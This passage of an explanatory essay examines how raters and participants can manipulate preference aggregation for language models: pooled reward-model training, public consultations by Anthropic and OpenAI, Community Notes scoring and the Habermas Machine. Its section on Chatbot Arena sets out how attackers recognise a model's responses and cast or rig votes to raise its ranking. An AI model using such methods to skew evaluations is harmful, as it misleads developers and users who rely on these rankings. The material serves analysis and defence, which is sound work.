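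A rater's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by her weight for it. It measures how much better the model is for her than one that tosses a coin on every query.

Suppose that in half of the queries the first response has two more points of detail, and in the other half it has two more points of caution. A model picks the detailed response 90% of the time and the cautious one 30% of the time. Its impact is 0.4 for detail and −0.2 for caution. If Ana has a weight of 1 for both features, her welfare is 0.2. Ben, with weights of 1 for detail and −2 for caution, gets 0.8. Cleo, with −1 for both, gets −0.2, so she would be better off with a coin toss.

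This description makes welfare easy to optimise because welfare, though a complicated function of the model's parameters, is a weighted sum of the model's impact, and the set of possible impacts is convex. Wojtowicz and colleagues also proved that every impact in the interior of this set corresponds to exactly one choice of the parameters that matter for the queries.

It also leads to a family of strategyproof rules, in which raters vote on each deployment query separately. An extra vote for a response must never reduce its chance of being chosen, and a unanimous favourite must win. Since rewards from different queries add up, Ana does best by voting for the response she prefers each time. Gibbard's theorem applies only if participants may rank whole outcomes in any order, so these rules need not be random dictatorships. They also don't need the hyperrectangle assumption, because raters vote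 on responses rather than features.

A company would not have to run these votes while people use the model. In the example, Ana and Ben prefer the detailed response and Cleo the brief one, while only Ana prefers the cautious response. A random dictatorship that draws a new rater for each query picks the detailed response two-thirds of the time and the cautious one a third of the time. A single model matches these probabilities if its scores give detail a weight of 0.35 and caution a weight of −0.35. The model's random choices then serve as the lottery, so the company doesn't need a separate model for each rater.

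With many queries and few features, one model can't reproduce the vote on every query. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that it can still give each rater the average welfare they would get from the lottery, or come as close as the company likes. Sometimes the model can only come close. For example, when all raters agree on every query, it would need infinite weights to always choose the response they prefer.

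### How much random dictatorship loses on real preferences

In the worst case, random dictatorship loses all the available welfare. Suppose Ana prefers one response by 18 points, and nine other raters prefer the alternative by 1 point each. Ana's choice is better for the group by an average of 0.9 points per person, but random dictatorship picks it only 10% of the time, less often than a coin toss would. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that no fixed set of probabilities for drawing raters removes this risk.

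This is worse than the earlier bound because the raters' scales differ. Random dictatorship always achieves at least 1/k of the best welfare if everyone's rewards run from 0 to 1, but here one rater can have eighteen times as much at stake as another. Pairwise labels are weak evidence of such differences, though. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, consistent labels imply strong preferences, so a careful rater may appear to care more than a careless one.

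Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the loss on four sets of real choices: which patient should get a kidney, which organisation should get donated food, whom a self-driving car should spare in a trolley problem, and which response from a language model is better. The language model set had 2,387 raters, and the food set had only 19. The researchers estimated each person's weights and compared random dictatorship with the policy that maximises total reward.

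| Choices about | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Average majority margin | Accuracy in predicting a person's other choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
| Model responses | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

A margin of 60 points means a split of 80% to 20%. The losses are smaller when people agree more. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features were good but disagreed about how much they mattered. The researchers also recomputed the lottery's welfare for random subsets of people to see how much it depended on who took part. They concluded that the pattern behind the worst case doesn't generally arise in these data.

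The trolley figure is the least reliable. The estimated weights predicted only 60% of people's other choices in a sample of 200, when guessing would get half right. Errors in the weights may make people seem to disagree more than they do. The assumption that rewards are weighted sums of features matters less. When the researchers allowed for nonlinear preferences, choosing the policy as if preferences were linear reduced welfare by at most 4%.

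Even a loss of 26% is large for a method with data from thousands of raters. Much of it probably comes from sometimes following the minority. If raters split 80–20 on a query and all care equally, a model that follows the vote shares improves on a coin toss only 60% as much as one that always sides with the majority. A majority vote on each query is also strategyproof and would avoid this loss, but the comparison leaves it out. Under majority voting, though, a group that is always in the minority would never get its way. When people's choices were nearly deterministic, random dictatorship spread welfare more evenly than either ordinary training or the welfare-maximising policy.

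Random dictatorship still left some raters of model responses worse off than a coin toss would. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to prevent this by maximising total reward subject to a minimum for each rater. In their data, a few raters with unusual preferences accounted for most of the resulting loss in total reward. But this method uses how strong raters say their preferences are, so it again gives them a reason to exaggerate.

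### When pooled labels can be trusted

Standard training pools all raters' labels and fits one reward model, without estimating weights for each rater. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that this method can be strategyproof, which seems to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples. It also seems to contradict a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which Kleine Buening and colleagues cite, that standard training in effect uses the Borda count, which rewards lying.

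An example shows how all of these results can be true. Five raters compare four responses in all six possible pairs. Three rank the responses a, b, c, d, and the other two, including Ben, rank them b, a, c, d. Ben lies by labelling c and d as better than a. The table shows what happens when the company fits one score per response to the pooled labels.

| | Ben is honest | Ben lies |
|---|---|---|
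| Response with the highest score | a | b |
| Chance that the model picks a over b | 60% | 43% |
| Average number of times the model picks a in the six pairs | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| The same for b | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| The same for c | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| The same for d | 0 | 0.2 |

If the company trains the model to always give the highest-scoring response, Ben's lie succeeds. When raters compare all pairs equally often, the highest-scoring response is the one that won the most comparisons, which is also how the Borda count picks a winner. Ben's false labels take two wins away from response a, which is enough to put response b ahead.

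Ben's lie fails if the model faces all six pairs equally often and chooses at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Fitting the scores ensures that the model picks each response as often, on average, as the raters did. After the lie, the model picks a less often and c and d more often. It picks b more often when the alternative is a, but less often against c and d combined, so b is picked no more often overall.

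The lie helps Ben again if the deployed model only has to choose between a and b. His labels on the other pairs still lower a's score, but the lower score no longer leads the model to make other choices he dislikes. A company that trains on one mix of prompts and deploys the model on another may therefore give raters a reason to lie.

Pooled training is thus strategyproof if the training queries match the deployment queries, the model randomises according to the formula, and each label shows only which response the rater prefers. If every rater also labels the same share of each kind of query, the result is a random dictatorship. In practice, training pushes the model towards high scores but usually penalises it for moving too far from the original model, so the result is probably between a random dictatorship and the Borda count.

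Labels can also show how strongly a rater prefers a response. If Ana's preferred response leads by 1 point, the formula predicts that she will choose it 73% of the time. By choosing it every time, she pulls the model further towards her view. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, any such exaggeration is better for her than honesty, and that more exaggeration is always better.

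This lie is fairly harmless. If the instructions ask Ana to pick the response she prefers on balance, choosing it every time is honest. If all raters do this, the result is the random dictatorship whose losses appear in the earlier table.

A rater also has little to gain by exaggerating, because she can affect the model only through her share of the labels. If her utility is 0 under the worst possible model and 1 under the best, she can gain at most half that share, or about 0.0002 when 2,387 raters contribute equally. If a hundred of them lied together, each could gain at most their combined share, about 0.04.

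These limits don't apply if the model always gives the response with the highest score, because one rater can then change which response wins when the scores are close. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples of manipulation, the company likewise always picks the best policy. Raters in those examples can also exaggerate how much they care about a feature, which they couldn't do with labels that show only a direction.

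The raters' shares must not depend on their answers. If the company drops raters who often disagree with the others, a rater with unusual views can keep her influence by hiding those views on questions she cares less about. Hao and Duan's online weights have the same weakness.

### Payments and tests with real raters

A company could also use payments to discourage participants from lying. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies this approach, with the company choosing both how to train the model and what participants pay.

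A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment would have stopped Ana from lying about bullet points. Her false report lowers the other raters' total reward by 0.9, so she would have to pay 0.9 for a gain of 0.1. Such payments require everyone to express their rewards in money. They might suit several firms that share a model and can each say what a better version is worth to them. They suit hired raters much less, because raters expect the company to pay them. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical in real applications.

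Kleine Buening and colleagues' preprint is purely theoretical, and Wojtowicz and colleagues computed their losses from existing choices without giving anyone a new reason to misreport, so neither shows how often raters would lie. The experiments on lying and strategic voting described earlier suggest that some raters would exaggerate if they cared about the result. But a pairwise label is an unusual kind of report, and Ana may not realise that she can influence the model by favouring bullet points, although a campaign group could easily tell its members to do so.

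A company could test this by telling some raters that their labels will shape a model they are going to use, and telling others, truthfully, that theirs won't. It should include pairs that differ only in a feature hardly anyone cares about, such as bullet points, since a sudden preference for that feature would suggest a coordinated lie. It should also show some pairs twice. In the kidney data, people contradicted themselves on 6.9% of repeated questions. If raters with a stake in the model contradict themselves much less often than the others, they may be exaggerating, or they may just be paying more attention. Asking both groups to explain a few of their choices could help distinguish these two explanations.

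## Consulting the public on how a deployed model should behave

Developers can also ask people which rules a model should follow, instead of having raters judge one response at a time. Participants know they are shaping a product many people use, so they may have more reason than hired raters to report strategically.

### Agreement across opinion groups

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 US adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The organisers then trained a model on the result (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

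A survey company recruited 1,002 people to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible". After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. The organisers started with 21 statements and participants submitted 1,127. After the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant entries, 275 remained. Participants cast 38,252 votes.

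Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.72. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing list of principles, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions and trained the model to follow them. The model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested than one trained on Anthropic's own list, and did about as well on language and maths.

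The organisers did not fix the groups or the cut-off in advance, and each omission gives people a reason to lie. If they had fixed both, this rule would have been strategyproof for anyone who judges each statement separately, because agreeing with a statement could only raise its score.

The list had room for only 95 ideas, so statements competed for places. Each statement received at most about 140 votes on average, or 70 per group if the groups were equal. Suppose x and y compete for the last place, and in each group 60 of the 70 people agree with x and 61 agree with y. Their scores are 0.735 and 0.759, so y gets the place. If three people in one group who like both but prefer x vote against y, y's score falls to 0.722 and x gets the place instead. *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* (2024) uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem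 to show that coordinated lies are a general problem when voters choose several winners by approval.

A participant can also gain by appearing to belong to the other group. Suppose 81 of the 90 members of one group and 8 of the 10 members of the other agree with a statement. Its score is 0.72, so it fails. Ana is in the large group and supports the statement. If she votes on other statements as the small group does, the software may place her in that group. The shares who agree then become 80 of 89 and 9 of 11, the score rises to 0.735, and the statement passes. Her false votes may help statements she dislikes, but she can limit this risk by casting them on statements whose outcome is not in doubt.

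The number of groups also affects whether a statement passes. With a cut-off of 0.723, a statement that 90% of every group supports passes if there are three groups (score 0.729) but fails if there are four (score 0.656).

### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a consultation on the Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, all able to read English. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts chosen by OpenAI, ranked four possible responses to every prompt and explained the ranking. Participants did not review the Model Spec itself.

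A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the biggest disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI reviewed these internally, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

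Participants could exaggerate a disagreement. Suppose the Model Spec ranks four responses a, b, c, d, and Ana's true ranking is b, a, c, d. She agrees with the document on five of the six pairs. If she moves a from second place to last, she agrees on only three, and the prompt looks more in need of a change. But she would have to guess which response the document favours, and her ranking is only one of many.

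Nobody can calculate how manipulable this process is, because its last step is a judgement by the company rather than a rule. That judgement can protect the result from suspicious reports, but it also means participants cannot tell what effect an honest report has. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with participants.

### Bridging scores

A *bridging* rule favours options that people with opposing views both support. The largest example is Community Notes on the social network X, where users write short notes that add context to misleading posts and other users rate the notes. Meta, TikTok and Google have adopted similar systems. A developer could use the same method to choose principles for an AI model.

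Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, some of whom work on the system at X, explain its core. A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The system estimates the numbers that best fit

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

A note becomes public only if its estimated helpfulness exceeds a threshold, typically 0.40. If only one side likes a note, the product of the two viewpoints accounts for most of that support, so the note's estimated helpfulness stays low.

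In a simplified version, every rater has a known viewpoint of −1 or +1 and all are equally lenient. A note's score is the average of the two sides' average ratings. If a hundred people at −1 rate a note 1 and Ben, the only rater at +1, rates it 0, the score is 0.5. Another hundred supporters at −1 would not change it. But if Ana, who is really at −1, has rated earlier notes as someone at +1 would, the system counts her rating of 1 on Ben's side and the score rises to 0.75.

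Even a bad rating can raise a note's score. Suppose a note's only raters are Dan, at viewpoint 0.5, and Eve, at 1, and both rate it 0.5. The system fits a straight line through the ratings and uses its height at viewpoint 0 as the score, which is 0.5. If someone else at viewpoint 1 rates the note 0, the average there falls to 0.25. The line now slopes down from Dan's rating, so the score rises to 0.75. The system in effect attributes the bad rating to the rater's viewpoint. Selvam and colleagues found that the real algorithm can also respond this way, so it cannot be strategyproof.

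They used X's published ratings to estimate how much effort a coordinated group would need. Among notes with at least ten ratings and a below-median score, up to 10.7% could have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings from accounts with suitable viewpoints. The estimate covers only the core of the system. X also looks for groups of accounts that rate together and has since added protections against this kind of false consensus.

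Withholding agreement may be even easier than faking it. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated data with 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they considered helpful, the system published only unhelpful notes. The saboteurs did not need to coordinate. X's filter removes raters who often disagree with the outcome, but above 12% the saboteurs had enough influence to shift the outcome towards their own ratings.

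The simulated figures depend on assumptions about how people rate, so they may be too pessimistic or too optimistic for a real consultation. Even with honest raters, the algorithm suppressed more than 40% of helpful notes in every realistic condition.

The choice of viewpoints also matters. X measures viewpoint on a single dimension "to avoid overfitting", according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). A principle for an AI model chosen this way could win support from left and right and still be unacceptable to, for example, most religious people or most people with disabilities.

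### Statements written by a model

A language model can also write the statements itself. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described the *Habermas Machine*, a system they had built and tested with more than 5,000 people in the UK. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question. One model drafts several group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The Schulze method, a voting rule, then picks a winner, which the members criticise and the system revises. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

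The Schulze method elects the statement that beats every other statement head to head, if there is one. Otherwise, it resolves the cycle by disregarding the weakest defeats. Suppose five members have the following preferences over three drafts.

| Member | Honest ranking |
|---|---|
| Ana | x, c, y |
| Ben | x, y, c |
| Cleo | c, x, y |
| Dan | c, x, y |
| Eve | y, c, x |

Statement c beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins. Now suppose Ana writes an opinion that hides her sympathy for c, and the model predicts the ranking x, y, c for her. Then y beats c by three to two, c still beats x by three to two, and x beats y by four to one. x and c each lose once by three to two, a narrower defeat than y's, so they tie. Ana prefers a coin toss between x and c to a certain win for c, so she gains.

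No other deterministic rule would solve this acceptably, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies here too. Misreporting may be harder in practice than in the example, because Ana has to guess how a model will interpret her text. But her text also influences which statements the model drafts, which gives her another way to affect the result.

*Generative social choice*, which Sara Fish, Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed in 2023, produces several statements instead of one. In a pilot, the researchers used it to summarise what a sample of US residents thought about personalised chatbots. One procedure looks for a statement that strongly appeals to a large enough group, assigns it to that group, and repeats this for everyone else. Its representation guarantees assume that participants report their views honestly.

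This procedure rewards people for hiding their support for a popular statement. Suppose six people choose two statements, each representing three of them. Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan love x. Ana, Eve and Finn quite like y, while Dan, Eve and Finn quite like z. The procedure first picks x and assigns it to Ana, Ben and Cleo, then picks z for Dan, Eve and Finn. If Ana hides her love of x, the procedure assigns x to Ben, Cleo and Dan, then picks y for Ana, Eve and Finn. Ana now likes both chosen statements instead of only one.

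### Votes on public leaderboards

Public votes also shape models through leaderboards, whose rankings influence which models people use and which developers get funding. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and ranks the models by score.

Researchers have tested how many false votes it would take to change the ranking, using past votes rather than the live site. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that an attacker could recognise a chosen model's responses with more than 95% accuracy, then simulated an attacker who votes only when that model appears. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who also votes on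 other pairs, since those votes change the scores of the model's rivals. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested similar attacks on a smaller set of votes.

| Study | Existing votes | Comparisons the attacker requests | Effect on the chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* | 1.7 million | 18,000, with 322 votes | From fifth place to fourth |
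| The same | 1.7 million | 206,000, with 3,127 votes | From fifth place to first |
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | 20,000 | Up about ten places on average |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Over 100,000 | Up to 10,000 | Up as many as 20 places |

The ten-place gain assumes the attacker knows which models wrote the responses. In a more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 votes, Min and colleagues' two methods gained five and three places on average. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of existing votes, so a larger leaderboard is safer, but not dramatically.

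Defences make attacks more expensive but don't rule them out. Without defences, the main expense was about $440 to train the software that recognises the model. Requiring people to log in, limiting votes per account and adding CAPTCHAs raise the cost of each account or vote. The site can also look for accounts that vote unusually, but an attacker who votes like an ordinary user on most pairs is harder to spot.

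Min and colleagues found that suspending accounts that repeatedly gave the same answer removed 80% of the simplest attack's gain. When they discarded votes that contradicted the models' past results, the stronger attacks still moved a model up six or seven places. This filter also discards honest votes from people with unusual preferences.

### When every vote is honest

Fleisig and colleagues also raised a model's rank without any false votes. One method was to submit prompts on which the model does well. Prompts in Hungarian, for example, moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. The other method was to enter extra copies of a different model. Each method moved models up by as many as 15 places, and the two together by as many as 45.

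To see why copies help, suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average share of wins against each rival.

| | Against a | Against b | Against c | Average with one c | Average with two copies of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model a | – | 35% | 90% | 62.5% | 71.7% |
| Model b | 65% | – | 70% | 67.5% | 68.3% |

Model b leads at first, but a second copy of c puts model a ahead because a beats c more often than b does. Fleisig and colleagues tried giving more weight to wins by strong models. The largest gain from added copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

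The organisers of a consultation have similar power over the questions. In the Anthropic consultation, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because training on principles could not give the model that ability. That reason is sensible, but an organiser could also remove a statement to avoid an awkward result. OpenAI chose all the prompts, so its participants could disagree only about matters the company had raised.

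Selective participation can distort a result as badly as misreporting. Suppose 6,000 of a product's 10,000 users oppose a rule and 4,000 support it. If 5% of opponents and 20% of supporters respond to an open survey, all truthfully, it records 300 votes against and 800 in favour. The rule appears to have 73% support, when only 40% of users support it.

### Duplicate identities

Under a strategyproof rule, a voter can't gain by casting a false ballot but can still gain by casting extra ones. In the earlier vote on a library budget, Dan could not raise the median of $30,000 by exaggerating. But if he also votes under two extra names and asks for his true ideal of $70,000 each time, the ballots become 10, 20, 30, 70, 70, 70 and 90 (in thousands of dollars), and the median rises to $70,000.

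A rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by casting additional ballots under other names. In 2008, Vincent Conitzer studied such rules that also treat all options alike and never leave anyone worse off for taking part. He showed that with two options, the most responsive of these rules chooses an option if everyone prefers it and otherwise selects one at random with equal probability. If 999 people prefer a and one prefers b, each option has a 50% chance. The rule can't give more weight to 999 ballots than to one, because one person might have cast them all.

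With more than two options, the best such rule draws two at random and applies the same test. It therefore gives up even more than the strategyproof rule that draws two options at random and picks the one the majority prefers.

Conitzer and Liad Wagman showed that a false-name-proof rule can do much better if each extra ballot takes some money or effort to cast. With two options, the chance that the best rule picks the majority's choice then approaches 1 as the group grows. This result is a reason to spend money on checking identities before looking for a more sophisticated rule. A survey company that recruits named people offers some protection against extra ballots, while an open web link offers almost none.

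Extra ballots also weaken the guarantees of approximately strategyproof rules. Under the exponential mechanism, for example, someone who controls a hundred ballots can gain as much as a member of a hundred-person coalition.

### Documented and possible manipulation

Most of the attacks described here are only known to be possible. The leaderboard studies used past votes, and for ethical reasons Fleisig and colleagues did not try their methods on a live ranking. When *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* came out in January 2025, the people running Chatbot Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. The examples of lying in the Anthropic and OpenAI consultations are also hypothetical.

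Better evidence comes from elsewhere. Fleisig and colleagues cite research documenting strategic voting and the nomination of extra candidates to help a favourite in Kiribati, a Pacific nation that uses the Borda count for some elections. These tactics seem to work far less well in Nauru, which awards points for each rank in the same way as the harmonic rule described earlier. Truong and colleagues mention reports of politically motivated ratings on Community Notes.

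Developers can gain an advantage without false votes or fake accounts. Fleisig and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues, who argued that LMArena's private tests of unreleased models and uneven sampling favoured some developers. The extent of this advantage is disputed.

A lack of documented cases of misreporting is only weak evidence that people vote honestly, because a false vote usually looks like a sincere one. But people don't necessarily exploit every weakness researchers find.

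### A checklist for judging a consultation

1. **Eligibility.** The organiser should say who may take part and how she prevents anyone from taking part twice. She should also say whom her conditions exclude. The Anthropic consultation excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI at a time when only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT.

2. **Sampling.** A random or representative sample is harder to flood than an open survey. The organiser should publish how many people she invited, how many responded and how they differ from the population. She should also report the number of votes on each statement, since a thousand participants may produce only 140 votes on each.

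3. **Question form.** Someone other than the organiser should review the list of questions, and she should publish every statement that she removed, merged or reworded, with reasons. Participants should be able to add questions. If the result depends on opinion groups, she should check whether it changes when she removes a topic or changes the number of groups.

4. **A rule fixed in advance.** Before collecting reports, the organiser should publish how she will form groups, score statements, set the cut-off and break ties. If a company keeps the right to overrule the result, it should say so at the start and explain each decision.

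5. **A stated manipulability estimate.** Besides the worst-case figure, the organiser should report the results of a search for profitable lies in realistic profiles. For each statement near the cut-off, she should report how many changed votes and how many extra accounts would reverse the result. If she plans to consult the same people again, the estimate should cover the whole series.

6. **Published data.** Outsiders need anonymised votes and the code to check the result and look for coordinated voting. Anthropic and OpenAI both published data from their consultations. As with repeated votes, the organiser should wait until the consultation closes before publishing them.
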